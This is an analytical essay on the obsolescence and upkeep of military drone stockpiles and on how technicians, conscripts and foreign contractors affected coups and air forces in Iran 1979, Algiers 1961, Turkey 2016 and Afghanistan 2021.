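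This type of battery works only once, so nobody can test the one that will fly, and makers have to activate samples from the same batch instead. Being single-use also makes it unsuitable for a bomber drone that flies a hundred missions. An FPV drone flies only once and could in principle use one for a short attack, but technicians would need another power source to test the drone and load its settings.

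### Outdated before the first flight

Ukraine's drones seldom stay in storage long enough for their batteries to wear out, but many have become obsolete while stored. In 2025 drone battalion commander Vyacheslav Lyutyi told Kobernyk and Tsuba (*Who will win the drone war*) that his men had to modify 900 of every 1,000 drones the state delivered. They had spent 2.8 million hryvnias the previous month on what was missing.

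In LB.ua's *We have to invest our own funds* (2025), Lyutyi explains that a brigade can't buy 10,000 drones and use them up gradually, because the enemy finds a countermeasure after the brigade has flown a hundred or so, and the rest are left in the warehouse. He would rather buy a part for 4,000 hryvnias than lose a drone worth 20,000 to 25,000, but he often has to wait for the part to arrive from China. At 4,000 hryvnias each, 2.8 million hryvnias buys 700 parts, so his figures are consistent if about a thousand drones arrived that month.

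Other estimates are lower. A sergeant in the 3rd Assault Brigade told LB.ua in October 2025 that his unit modifies half the drones it receives. In September 2025, Serhii Sternenko, who heads a large charity that supplies drones, said more than half of two million state-bought FPV drones were sitting unusable in warehouses (Haladei, 2025, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*). He blamed delivery times of one to six months and the General Staff, which chose the models.

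These percentages measure different things. The 3rd Assault Brigade changes frequencies to suit its own ground stations and its own part of the front, so some of its drones would need work even if they arrived the day after assembly. Other drones have cheap cameras or lack the second battery that crews need in strong wind, which are faults of purchasing rather than age. Sternenko also raises money to fix the problem he describes. But the problem is hardly in doubt. In *Ukraine produces a lot of drones, but there are still not enough*, Kobernyk raised it in mid-2025 with the head of the state's Defence Procurement Agency, who agreed and said the state would now pay makers to change the frequencies of finished drones.

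The Sternenko Community Foundation runs a workshop that adapts supplied drones to each unit's targets and the jamming it faces, according to the foundation's *ReDrone*. The workshop refits up to 2,000 drones a month, mostly by replacing video transmitters, and strips the worst for motors and controllers (TechRadar's *The second life of drones*). At that rate, refitting the million drones in Sternenko's estimate would take over 40 years. Either brigades do nearly all of this work themselves, or most of the drones will never fly, or the estimate is too high.

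Faster delivery prevents much of the waste. TechRadar reports that a frequency that stayed usable for six months in 2023 now lasts three or less, so a drone that takes six months to arrive has a radio set to a frequency that no longer works. The defence ministry's ordering platform delivered 38,683 drones in its first two months, in an average of ten days, or about a ninth of those three months.

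### Stockpiles or factories

Countries at peace have no front to use up their drones before they become obsolete. *Unprepared for Drone War?* (McNabb, 2026) describes European governments that want a reserve but fear buying equipment that is out of date on arrival. A BCG consultant told Euronews that drones evolve every three to six months. Finland's defence minister has said a model can be out of date a month after it enters storage, according to *Buy the loop, not the snapshot*, a 2026 essay by a Swedish ambassador for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences.

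Colonel Dustin Thomas, whose command oversees American drone contracts, argues against large stocks in Breaking Defense's *In the rush to buy drones, make sure not to stockpile obsolescence* (2026). In his example, an army buys 100,000 drones for $1,000 each and uses 30,000 before the enemy finds a countermeasure, so each drone it used has cost $3,333. He would rather store components and keep flexible factories that can change a design within days or weeks. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, also warns against stockpiling now and prefers to invest in people and industry (CUAS Hub's *EU defence minister warns Europe will need millions of drones*).

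Thomas mentions upgrades as an alternative to scrapping the other 70,000, but does not price them. At Lyutyi's prices, a new part costs 16 to 20 per cent of the drone's price. Before labour, refitting 70,000 drones would cost $11 million to $14 million and bring the cost of each useful drone down to about $1,110 to $1,140. This works only if the old radio comes out easily and someone has the right new one. Bob Tollast, quoted in RUSI's *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026), similarly said that drones sent to Ukraine as aid achieve little if nobody can modify them quickly.

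The argument for stockpiling drones is that factories need time to increase production. Kubilius estimates that a country like Lithuania would need three million drones a year in a high-intensity war, or about 8,200 a day. If production rose steadily from nothing to that rate over 90 days, the army would have to start with about 370,000 in store, or 740,000 if it took six months. NATO's deputy supreme commander in Europe says that even a million munitions and drones would not be enough unless industry could replace them as fast as forces used them (UK Defence Journal's *DSACEUR warns NATO must match Ukraine drone output*). *Reforging the Arsenal of Democracy*, which is about munitions in general, recommends both large reserves and factories that are already running.

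A promise of rapid production is also hard to check in advance. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences essay, no European state has yet used a contract of this kind to expand production in an emergency. A commentary for RUSI notes that China makes about 90 per cent of the world's sintered magnets, which are used in drone motors, and that its export restrictions have already strained Ukrainian production.

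Stockpiles can also help keep factories open. The Kyiv School of Economics proposes a national reserve of cheap drones in the United States, where manufacturers produce fewer than 100,000 small drones a year. Regular orders for the reserve would keep small companies in business from one budget to the next.

The Swedish essay recommends a sensible compromise of enough finished drones for the first days of a war, stocks of scarce parts, and contracts that require updates. Interceptor drones need a permanent stock because intruders already enter European airspace in peacetime. Germany's new contracts for attack drones let the state request changes up to twice a year, but if a radio becomes outdated after only three months, even drones updated twice a year would be outdated half the time. The essay is too optimistic in suggesting that components, unlike software, need not age, because its scarce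 parts include lithium cells, which an army would have to use up or replace every few years.

Taiwan probably has a stronger case for storing finished drones than any NATO country. China, its likely attacker, makes most of the world's drone parts, and a blockade could keep out supplies from anywhere else, whereas Ukraine has been able to import parts over land. But an attack might come years after Taiwan buys the drones, so it would need to have spare radios, and people to fit them, on the island before a blockade began.

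Storing parts instead of finished drones also makes a coup harder, but only slightly, because someone has to assemble the drones first. Ukrainian border guards allow two hours per drone, and at that rate ten technicians could assemble 100 drones in two ten-hour days.

### Keeping 10,000 drones usable

A storage crew first has to know what is in the warehouse. Soldiers in the International Legion for Defence of Ukraine sort drones by frame size, control frequency and video frequency. The storage crew would then check for corrosion and swollen batteries, return the batteries to half charge, run the motors and radios, and fly some of the drones. It would also install new software and replace failed or obsolete parts. Changing a control or video channel usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, including the settings, according to Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians*,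 a Ukrainian unit's account.

Armed forces seldom publish how many of their stored drones work, so this example assumes that 5 per cent of the working drones in a stock of 10,000 develop a fault each year. Inspecting a drone takes 30 minutes, repairing one takes an hour, and fitting a new radio takes 45 minutes. The table shows the number of drones in working order and the running total of person-hours spent.

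| Treatment | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches them | 9,500 (0 hours) | 9,025 (0 hours) | 8,574 (0 hours) |
| Yearly inspection, no repairs | 9,500 (5,000 hours) | 9,025 (9,750 hours) | 8,574 (14,263 hours) |
| Yearly inspection and repair | 10,000 (5,500 hours) | 10,000 (11,000 hours) | 10,000 (16,500 hours) |
| The same, with a new radio each year | 10,000 (13,000 hours) | 10,000 (26,000 hours) | 10,000 (39,000 hours) |

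Inspection shows the owner which drones to leave behind, but by itself it does not increase the number that work. If he only wants to know how many work, he can test a random sample of 200, which takes 100 hours and gives the failure rate to within about three percentage points.

Three full-time technicians, each working 1,800 hours a year, could inspect and repair the whole stock, and seven could also replace the radios once a year. But if an enemy takes three months to start jamming a new frequency, the stock would still be outdated for the other nine months of the year. Replacing the radios every three months would take about 20 technicians and four sets of radios a year.

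Waiting to fit new radios until a war seemed close would be cheaper. The job would take 7,500 hours of labour, or ten days for 63 people working 12 hours a day. It might take more than twice as long, since the workshop described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian hipsters make drones* needs nearly two hours of labour per drone, assuming its men also work 12 hours a day.

### One use, and no jammers

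A coup plotter may need his force to work only once, as Ukraine did when it hid drones near Russian airfields for a single attack in 2025. If he needs 100 drones and nobody has maintained the stock for three years, he can take 130 and have a better than 99 per cent chance that at least 100 work. Six technicians could test all 130 in a day. A storage crew that stopped work a year before the coup would therefore hinder him very little.

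The calculation assumes that drones fail independently. If all 130 came from one batch with a bad solder joint, or spent a summer in the same hot container, most of them could fail together. A plotter who avoided test flights for fear of attracting attention might not discover the problem until the day of the coup.

Outdated drones, like drones that have missed a software update, would hardly hinder a coup plotter whose opponents had no jammers. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, complained to makers who test their products far from the front that "even a stool flies in Kyiv". He meant that such tests don't show whether a drone will work in combat, but a plotter's drones would have to fly in a capital. Many of the drones that Lyutyi's men have to modify might work there as delivered, unless loyal army units brought jammers.

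Outdated drones may also be easier to obtain than new ones. TechRadar reports that Ukrainian units with hundreds of unwanted drones have offered them in military chat groups in exchange for scarce parts. A plotter could collect a small force this way without raising suspicion, but would still need explosives, which armies usually guard more closely than airframes, and someone able to fit them.

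## Technicians and conscripts in Iran in 1979, Algiers in 1961 and Turkey in 2016

A plotter with a warehouse of working drones may need his technicians for only a day or two, so their power to stop him depends on what they do in that time. Nobody has yet seized a country with robots, but air forces also depend on technicians, who have had to choose a side in a few struggles for power. In Iran in February 1979, air force technicians helped bring down the monarchy, mainly by fighting.

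### The homafaran

The Shah of Iran expanded his air force from 22,000 people and 140 combat aircraft in 1971 to 100,000 people and 459 combat aircraft in 1978, according to Roberts (1996) in *Khomeini's Incorporation of the Iranian Military*. The number of people per combat aircraft rose from 157 to 218, although these figures include all personnel, not only maintenance crews. Many of the aircraft were advanced American models, such as the F-4 and the F-14, and the Shah relied on foreign advisers and a corps of Iranian technicians, the homafaran, to keep them working.

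The homafaran were civilians on contracts, but they wore uniform and ranked between the officers and the sergeants. Officers and enlisted men treated them as outsiders. They were well paid, according to Roberts, but private companies would have paid them much more, and the armed forces made them stay after their contracts had run out. This eased a shortage of skilled labour, but it also kept angry people on bases with aircraft and weapons.

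The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and the opposition leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, returned from exile on 1 February. *The Iranian Military Under the Islamic Republic* (Schahgaldian, 1987) reports that some air force personnel declared their support for him at a military parade that day. Technicians began to join street demonstrations two days later. On 8 February the newspaper Kayhan filled its front page with a photograph of homafaran (air force technicians) in uniform saluting Khomeini.

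### The fighting at Doshan Tappeh

Shooting broke out the next day at the Doshan Tappeh air base in Tehran. Roberts, who calls the base Farahabad, writes that on 10 February soldiers fired on technicians demonstrating for Khomeini. Schahgaldian describes heavy shooting between rival military factions on 9 February. The fighting probably began on the night of 9 February and continued the next day. Reported death tolls range from 20 to 70.

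The Shah's Imperial Guard attacked the technicians with tanks and helicopters. Air force cadets, officers and a growing number of civilians joined the defenders, and the Guard's badly planned attack failed. Elsewhere in Tehran, revolutionaries saw that the army had split and began attacking barracks and police stations. On 11 February General Gharabaghi, the chief of staff, declared the armed forces neutral and ordered the troops back to barracks. The last government the Shah had appointed fell the same day.

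Roberts thinks the homafaran were the most important unit the revolutionaries won over, and that they caused the army's final split. Roberts seems right about the timing, but the army was already close to collapse. Thousands of soldiers had deserted after the Shah left, and some generals were negotiating with the revolutionaries. Commanders had kept some units in barracks for fear that the men would change sides if they met demonstrators. Fearing a coup, the Shah had also forbidden the heads of the army, navy and air force to deal with each other directly, so they had little practice acting together. If the technicians had stayed loyal, something else might well have set off the same collapse a few weeks later.

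Their refusal to work contributed much less. The government was trying to control crowds with infantry and tanks, which did not require F-14s. If every homafar had gone home on 9 February, the fighters would have become harder to fly over the following days, but the Imperial Guard would still have had its tanks. The homafars' trade helped the revolution mainly because it put them inside a base in the capital, where an attack on them forced other soldiers to take sides.

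The Iranian technicians were also opposing the existing government, as a coup plotter might have wanted to do. Technicians who can stop a coup can also help overthrow a government that is trying to stop one. Whether their power protects anyone's freedom depends on whom they support.

### Keeping the American aircraft flying

The new state soon needed the technicians' skills. It expelled the foreign military advisers and technicians and froze or cancelled many of the Shah's arms contracts. By July 1979 about 60 per cent of Iran's own military personnel had deserted, according to an estimate that Schahgaldian cites.

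The effect on the aircraft took months to become severe. *McNair Paper 48 Chapter 5*, from the online edition of Roberts's study, reports that supply problems caused a breakdown in maintenance that "in effect grounded the air force". Roberts describes this just before the purges of January 1980, nearly a year after the revolution. The clerics still kept power throughout that year because they relied on armed militias and revolutionary committees on the ground.

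Iran's new government had good reason to distrust the air force. In July 1980 several hundred paratroopers went to an air base near Hamadan to begin a coup, but the government had learned of the plot and arrested many of them on arrival (Gasiorowski 2002, *The Nuzhih Plot and Iranian Politics*). Two men who had helped prepare the coup told Schahgaldian in interviews that former officers had discussed the details openly in Paris cafés. Better discipline might not have kept the plot secret. If each of 300 recruits had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them would was only about 5 per cent (0.99^300).

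About 50 executions followed, most of them of air force personnel. Iraq invaded in September 1980. Schahgaldian judged that Iran's air force performed impressively in the first days of the war, which is hard to reconcile with its grounding earlier that year. Part of the explanation may be that the purges had removed few technicians. By that September the state had purged about 12,000 people from the armed forces, and President Bani-Sadr said that more than 80 per cent came from the ground forces, which leaves fewer than 2,400 for all the other services together. A grounded air force can also often get some aircraft flying by taking parts from the rest.

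The government then brought back people it had dismissed. It released pilots from prison in 1981 and 1982, and most of those who returned in 1981 were pilots or technical staff. Schahgaldian says some came back out of patriotism and others because they were unemployed and had families to support. A plotter could also appeal to technicians' patriotism or need for work, though he would probably have to wait weeks for them to return.

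None of this fully replaced what Iran had lost. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says that mechanics had stripped a fairly large number of the aircraft for parts by 1987, but it gives no source. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the air force failed to set up proper training for new technicians in its early years. Decades later, as older technicians retired, it was pooling the rest in central teams that served the whole force. Iran's experience suggests that skilled technicians can be very hard to replace over ten years and still have little power over who rules in the first ten months. A government can also replace technicians it distrusts with foreign contractors, but Iran had just sent its foreigners home.

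### Algiers: conscripts with radios

The revolt in Algiers in April 1961 is a closer example of ordinary soldiers stopping a coup by refusing to take part. President Charles de Gaulle had decided to negotiate over Algeria's independence from France, and a group of retired generals led by Maurice Challe tried to prevent it. Early on 22 April, a Foreign Legion regiment of about 1,000 paratroopers took the key points of Algiers in three hours. They were professional soldiers who already had their weapons and vehicles, so clerks and mechanics could not have done much to stop them at that stage.

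The revolt ran into trouble before most conscripts had to choose a side. The commanders in Oran and Constantine refused Challe's demand to join. The plotters also planned to land paratroopers on airfields near Paris, but French intelligence found out. The authorities arrested one general and six other officers in Paris and banned flights from the city's airfields the same day.

De Gaulle spoke on television and radio on the evening of 23 April, 37 hours after the rebels had announced on Algiers radio that the army was in control, and forbade every soldier to obey the rebels. The rebels had taken a transmitter outside Algiers, killing a sergeant who defended it, but they could not stop broadcasts from France. Conscripts listened on small battery-powered radios, then a recent invention. They refused in large numbers to follow the rebel officers, and in some units they locked those officers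 up. Several regiments whose senior officers had promised support never took part, and Challe surrendered on 26 April.

Many of the army's clerks, drivers and signallers were conscripts, so the refusal reached its support units as well as its infantry. Some accounts describe soldiers losing orders and delaying messages, and air crews flying transport aircraft from Algeria to France. It is hard to tell how much the missing orders mattered, because a message lost on purpose looks the same as one lost through carelessness. The effect of removing the aircraft is easier to judge, because the rebels could not have reached Paris without them. Transport crews could therefore have stopped the second half of the plan, the landing there, by themselves, although the government was expecting it by then.

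The officers who held back probably did the most damage to the revolt, because they confined it largely to Algiers while it still had the advantage of surprise. The conscripts then made it almost impossible for the revolt to grow, since a colonel who wanted to join could no longer count on his regiment to follow him. The president's broadcast made it less risky for conscripts to disobey. On 22 April, a conscript who disobeyed risked being the only one in his barracks to do so. After the broadcast, he knew that the others had heard the same order from the president, and that they knew he had heard it too.

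### Turkey: tankers over Ankara

The attempted coup against Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on the night of 15 July 2016 depended much more on machines. The rebels had about six F-16 fighters and 15 pilots at Akıncı, an air base near Ankara, according to Reuters reporting cited in The War Zone's *The Harrowing Tale of Erdogan’s Aerial Escape to Istanbul*. Tanker aircraft, which refuel fighters in flight, came from İncirlik, a base in the south that American forces also use.

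The number of tankers that took part is uncertain. The War Zone gives two. *F-16s were aerially refueled 20 times during the failed coup*, by the state broadcaster TRT World, reports that radar records show three, which refuelled the fighters at least 20 times. The Aviationist's *All the details about the air ops and aerial battle over Turkey* (2016) mentions reports of up to four. A defence ministry report to parliament also linked İncirlik's tankers to the rebel F-16s, according to Daily Sabah's *Defense Ministry report reveals İncirlik Air Base links to putschist F-16 pilots* (2017). The government had political reasons to stress that link, but it is unlikely to have invented it, because The Aviationist confirmed one tanker from signals that a private receiver in Ankara recorded.

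The table combines the tankers' flight times from TRT World with events on the ground from the Turkish Foreign Ministry and a conversation in Hürriyet Daily News' *July 15 and İncirlik Air Base (1)*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:45 and 21:50, 15 July | Two tankers leave İncirlik |
| 02:30, 16 July | Thirteen soldiers fail to take the presidential complex; an intelligence spokesman says the coup has failed |
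| 02:42 | Rebel aircraft bomb parliament |
| 05:28 and 06:03 | The two tankers land |
| 09:34 | The pilot of a tanker still in the air tells Akıncı that he has orders to land |
| 09:40 | Two hundred soldiers surrender in Ankara |

The six fighters refuelled twenty times between them over about eight hours, or roughly once every two and a half hours each. Without the tankers, the rebels would have had to start landing before midnight or soon after. They held Akıncı and could have refuelled there, but that would have exposed them. According to the defence news site Quwa, loyal F-16s set out to attack Akıncı, probably to damage its runways, and İncirlik's tankers kept the rebel jets flying. But the tankers could not supply bombs, so a fighter that had dropped its load had to land somewhere with a crew able to rearm it.

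Aerial refuelling was a bottleneck that very few people controlled. A tanker of this type normally flies with a crew of three, so nine people could keep the rebel jets in the air all night once ground crews had filled the tanks. If the ground crews had refused at nine in the evening, they could have shortened the air campaign considerably. But fuelling a tanker was a routine job, and their commander was evidently on the rebels' side. According to *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016), he walked across the tarmac to ask the Americans for asylum. They refused, and the Turkish authorities later arrested him. Some of his mechanics may have learned of the coup only from the news.

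The power cut at İncirlik on about 16 July came too late to stop the tankers, at least two of which had already taken off. The base had no mains electricity until 22 July, but the American forces there used generators to launch and recover aircraft (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*). An air base with generators and stored fuel can evidently work for days without the grid. A power cut would have been more useful if it had stopped the fuel pumps before the first tanker left, but the government didn't yet know that it needed to.

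The coup failed even though its aircraft flew all night. Quwa reports that a rebel F-16 locked its radar onto Erdoğan's plane but did not shoot it down, for reasons that remain unclear. The US Congressional Research Service says that resistance by loyal security forces and civilians foiled the attempt after the rebels failed to seize Erdoğan, who still addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. The tankers were essential to the air campaign, so if their crews had refused to work, they would probably have prevented some of the bombing without changing the outcome.

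### Whether a mechanic can change what officers expect

Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win explains why fuel and firepower had so little effect on the outcomes. He treats a coup as a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. His book *Seizing power* draws on 300 hours of interviews and a set of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

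Singh thinks a plotter can be both weaker and less popular and still succeed if he convinces the army that he has already won, which Singh calls "making a fact" (Australian Outlook). Generals do this more easily than captains because they have more contacts and more control over information, and their coups succeed more often. Singh is arguing against two older views: Edward Luttwak's, which treats coups largely as battles won by the side with better tactics, and another that treats them as a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side.

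If he is right, a mechanic's refusal can both ground aircraft and persuade officers that the coup is failing.

A calculation shows how the second effect might work. Suppose an officer must pick a side, and joining a coup that fails would be four times as bad for him as opposing one that succeeds. If p is the chance of success, he should join only if 4 × (1 − p) is less than p, so p must be above 80 per cent. He first puts the chance at 85 per cent, then hears some news. The likelier such news is in a failing coup compared with a successful one, the more it should lower his estimate. The ratios in the table are invented.

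| News | How much likelier if the coup is failing | New chance of success | Does he join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few mechanics are absent | 1.2 times | 83% | Yes |
| A whole air base has walked out | 3 times | 65% | No |
| A battalion has declared for the government | 10 times | 36% | No |

A few absent mechanics are weak evidence to other officers that a coup faces opposition, because mechanics are sometimes absent anyway. A battalion commander can let his colleagues know by telephone that several hundred armed men may oppose the coup. For mechanics to have a similar effect, they must act together and other units must find out. The homafaran, Iran's air force technicians, met both conditions, first with a front-page photograph and then with a battle in the capital. A quiet walkout from a provincial hangar would probably have had much less effect.

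Mechanics could also affect expectations about whether a coup will succeed by keeping aircraft on the ground. The rebel jets over Ankara flew low enough to frighten residents and made sonic booms through the night, which showed the rebels' strength to officers who had not yet chosen a side. An empty sky would have suggested weakness. If a plotter relied on robots to surround a ministry and some stopped moving because their batteries were flat, that might be just as discouraging to undecided officers, who could see it on television.

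The walkout might not need to be real. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people spread word that soldiers were abandoning the coup in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey them and called off the attack on parliament. Opponents of a coup could spread a similar story about its mechanics, though the plotter could counter it by showing his aircraft in flight.

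Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh claims too much. Seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely come from Ghana, and his data begin only in 1950, later than Orbach's own examples. In Germany in July 1944, officers who might have joined the plot gave up once they knew Hitler was alive, because they thought soldiers who admired him would not follow anyone else. In Japan in February 1936, the emperor's opposition ended a revolt that some senior officers had seemed ready to support. These cases suggest that Singh gives too little weight to ideology and civilians. Turkey's rebels in 2016 also took over a television station and announced that they had won, much as Singh would have advised, but too many other channels were still working.

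Those objections make technicians a little more important. If ideology and civilians can matter, so can the religious and political feelings that led the homafaran to side with Khomeini, or the actions of a contractor or clerk. In Algiers, the conscripts' refusal fits Singh's theory well, since it spread after a broadcast that everyone heard. His finding about rank is harder to apply there, because Challe and his colleagues were retired generals who no longer had the authority of a command.

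### For and against a technicians' veto

Tanker crews and the people who fuel their aircraft can stop an all-night air campaign by refusing to work, and transport crews can do the same to an invasion across the sea. In both cases the group was small, nobody could have trained a replacement that night, and the plan would have stalled within hours. Technicians also tend to differ somewhat from the officers who give the orders. The homafaran differed in status and the conscripts in Algiers in background, which made both groups less likely to share the plotters' loyalties.

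One argument against relying on support crews to stop a coup is that they have often done their work before anyone asks for their agreement. The mechanics at İncirlik had presumably serviced the tankers as usual, and the paratroopers in Algiers had been armed long before April. Technicians can also help the plotters by carrying on with their normal duties until the situation is clear, which looks like the safe choice. A technician ordered to fill a fuel tank may not know that he is helping a coup, unlike a soldier ordered to shoot at a crowd.

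In addition, a coup rarely depends on a single tool. The Turkish rebels also had tanks in the streets, and Challe held Algiers for several days without landing any paratroopers near Paris. Technicians can often deny plotters one tool, but this stops the coup only if the plotters have no other. For most of the twentieth century, plotters also had infantry, who can hold a building for several days with what they carry.

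### Coups that technicians did not stop

Algeria, by then independent, had a coup four years after the generals' revolt. On 19 June 1965 the defence minister, Colonel Houari Boumédiène, had President Ahmed Ben Bella and his closest supporters arrested. Nobody died, and the new rulers met little resistance. The army's drivers, signallers and mechanics did not change the outcome, and it is hard to see how they could have. Boumédiène was already in charge of the army, and the coup consisted mostly of a few arrests. Most of his support staff learned of it too late to refuse to help.

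The crisis of May 1958 is a closer comparison with 1961. French officers in Algeria rebelled against the government in Paris, including Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, who also took part in the 1961 revolt. The Fourth Republic fell within weeks, and de Gaulle returned to power. This was only partly a coup, since politicians in Paris gave in to the threat of force and handed over power themselves. But the army had the same kinds of conscripts, trucks and transport aircraft as in 1961, and no mass refusal stopped the rebels. The difference in 1961 was that a popular president told the conscripts to use the power their jobs gave them, which was about the same both times.

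Iran, Algiers and Turkey alone are not enough to estimate the power of support staff. People remember these cases partly because technicians, conscripts or tankers had a visible role in them, and nobody writes much about mechanics who came to work as usual during a coup. Suppose that support crews refused in 10 coups out of 100, and that eight of those ten failed, as did 45 of the other 90. Even if refusal made no difference and half of all coups failed anyway, eight or more out of ten would fail by chance about one time in 18. A proper test would need to record what the technicians did in all 471 coup attempts in Singh's data, including those in which they did nothing.

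Even a strong pattern of refusals preceding failed coups could mislead, because people find it easier to refuse when a coup is already failing. In Algiers the mass refusal came after commanders in two cities had declined to join and the plan for Paris had leaked. Some of the conscripts were probably stopping the coup and others abandoning it, but both would count as refusals that preceded its failure.

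The record of coup attempts might also understate the technicians' influence. A general who expects his ground crews to refuse may never attempt a coup, so any list of attempts would omit the cases in which they had the most power. Past plotters could fall back on infantry. A plotter who replaced his infantry with robots would need the robots' mechanics within days or hours, so those mechanics would have more power over him than İncirlik's had over the rebels in Turkey. To use that power, they would still have to find out what he was doing before he finished.

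## Air forces maintained by foreign contractors: Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia

In the early summer of 2021 the Afghan air force lost the foreign contractors who did most of the repairs on six of its seven types of aircraft. These technicians left because the United States had promised the Taliban that they would, not because they had gone on strike or changed sides. Their departure is the closest thing to an experiment in removing a support crew, but its effects are hard to separate from those of the war Afghanistan was losing at the same time.

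### Who repaired the Afghan aircraft

The best figures come from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the watchdog for American spending there. SIGAR's audit *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), which the Pentagon first received in January 2021, shows how Afghans and contractors divided the work in March 2020. The last column of the table assumes that the shares measure hours of labour.

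| Aircraft | Afghan share | Contractors' share | Afghan labour needed without contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi-17 transport helicopter | 95% | 5% | 1.05 times as much |
| C-208 light transport and its armed version, the AC-208 | 40% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| C-130 transport, A-29 attack aircraft, MD-530 attack helicopter | 30% or less | 70% or more | At least 3.3 times |
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 30% or less; none in late 2019 | 70% or more | At least 3.3 times |

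Afghans could maintain the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter, because they had flown it for years. In 2017 American advisers expected them to do all of its maintenance by 2019. But the United States was already replacing it with the more complex Black Hawk, partly in protest at Russia's annexation of Crimea and partly because Russian parts were hard to get. The change delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). Until then, the foreign contractors who maintained the Black Hawks would be able to ground them by stopping work.

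The Afghan air force's records overstated how many trained mechanics it had. By May 2020 it had filled 745 of its 770 maintenance posts, but foreign training programmes had produced only 151 maintainers. In 2019 the payroll system listed 1,538 people in maintenance jobs, of whom about 1,100 had no certificate or belonged elsewhere. That September, 152 people held posts maintaining Black Hawks, but contractors did all the work. A ruler who relied on the payroll count would have badly overestimated how long he could manage without contractors.

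New recruits could not have replaced the contractors in time. A mechanic first had to learn English, then take 600 hours of classes, or about 15 weeks full-time. He then worked in his unit for 18 to 24 months before he could start intermediate training. The agreement with the Taliban, signed on 29 February 2020, gave the contractors 14 months to leave.

The contractors had little reason to speed up the training. Rempfer (2018), in *Afghan air force must start maintaining its own aircraft, report says*, describes a contract clause that left contractors doing all the maintenance even though 45 qualified Afghan mechanics were present. An American general got around this by setting aside one day a week for Afghans to work alone, and for the A-29 he chose the contractor's day off. SIGAR notes that many contracts did require firms to teach, but commanders needed aircraft that day. An experienced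 contractor could presumably get one ready faster than a trainee, so greed need not explain much of the delay in training.

### After the contractors left

The official warnings were accurate but vague. AviationPros' *Afghan Air Force Won't be Combat Effective 'Within Months' if Advisers Leave* reports that another American inspector general called the force "completely dependent" on contractors and expected every type of aircraft to stop being combat effective within months if they left. Based on the labour figures alone, the Mi-17 should have lasted longer than the other aircraft. SIGAR urged the military to finish a fallback plan, and the advisers replied in November 2020 that they were working on one.

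| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | The United States agrees to remove troops and contractors within 14 months |
| 1 May 2021 | The original deadline passes |
| May 2021 | The United States ends on-site contract maintenance |
| June 2021 | The last American contractors leave, by SIGAR's account |
| July 2021 | American forces leave Bagram air base at night and cut its electricity |
| August 2021 | The Afghan government falls |

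The June date is approximate because the Pentagon never gave SIGAR a definitive one. Five of the seven types of aircraft lost readiness that month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were out of action "in a matter of months". Sadat had reason to blame the Americans, but a second general also said most of the Black Hawks soon stopped flying.

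Sadat's figure allows a rough estimate of how quickly the Black Hawks became unusable. If all of them were working when the contractors left and 60 per cent stopped over three months, then each month about 26 per cent of those still working needed a repair that nobody could do (0.74^3 is about 0.4). If the contractors had stayed and taken a month over each repair, about 79 per cent of the helicopters would have been available at any time (1 ÷ 1.26).

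At the same pace, only 3 per cent of the helicopters would have gone out of service in the first three days. A coup plotter would therefore hardly notice if his foreign mechanics left on the first morning, provided that his own soldiers could fuel, check and arm the aircraft. They might not be able to, since the American advisers trusted the Afghans to prepare only some of their aircraft types for flight without help.

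### Repairs by video call

After contractors left Afghanistan, they could help only through what SIGAR calls "virtual engagements". An experienced mechanic can look at a crack through a phone camera and advise whether the aircraft should fly, but he can't turn a spanner or feel that a bearing is loose.

Afghan conditions made remote help harder still. In 2020 the advisers postponed handing over routine maintenance of the A-29 because they doubted the mechanics' English, and mechanics need better English to follow a video call than to work beside someone who can point at a part. Contractors had also run the computer system that recorded the security forces' supplies. Former officials told SIGAR that after the contractors left, Afghan staff had almost no way to consult it. Even if an adviser on a video call identified the part a helicopter needed, the mechanic might not be able to find out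 which depot held it.

Video calls also did not add mechanics. To make up for the missing contractors on the C-208, the calls would have had to make each Afghan mechanic two and a half times as productive. The Black Hawk fleet may have had almost no Afghan mechanics to advise. Its grounding suggests that the calls did little to make up for the loss of contractors, although SIGAR does not assess the calls separately.

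Remote guidance should work better where many people can do the manual work but few can diagnose the fault. For example, when a Ukrainian drone workshop has a strange video fault, the manufacturer's engineer may need only ten minutes on the telephone to identify it. A plotter with enough loyal soldiers could use such advice to replace some of his technicians, but he would then depend on an engineer who could refuse to help.

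### Contractors, overuse and morale

*After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021) reports that the Afghan air force carried out 491 attacks in June 2021 and that every type of aircraft was flying at least 25 per cent beyond its recommended maintenance interval. American airstrikes had fallen from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, so the Afghans had to do more of the bombing. They also had to supply bases by air because the Taliban threatened the roads.

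Overuse and the loss of contractors each made the other more harmful, because hard flying causes more faults and without contractors the faults stay unrepaired. Sadat told SIGAR that after the withdrawal every aircraft that had battle damage or was due for maintenance stayed on the ground. In the Black Hawk example, halving the rate of breakdowns would have left 66 per cent of the helicopters flying after three months instead of about 40. Keeping the contractors while flying just as hard would have left 79 per cent. On these assumptions keeping the contractors would have helped more, but if repairs took three months instead of one, halving the rate of breakdowns would have helped more.

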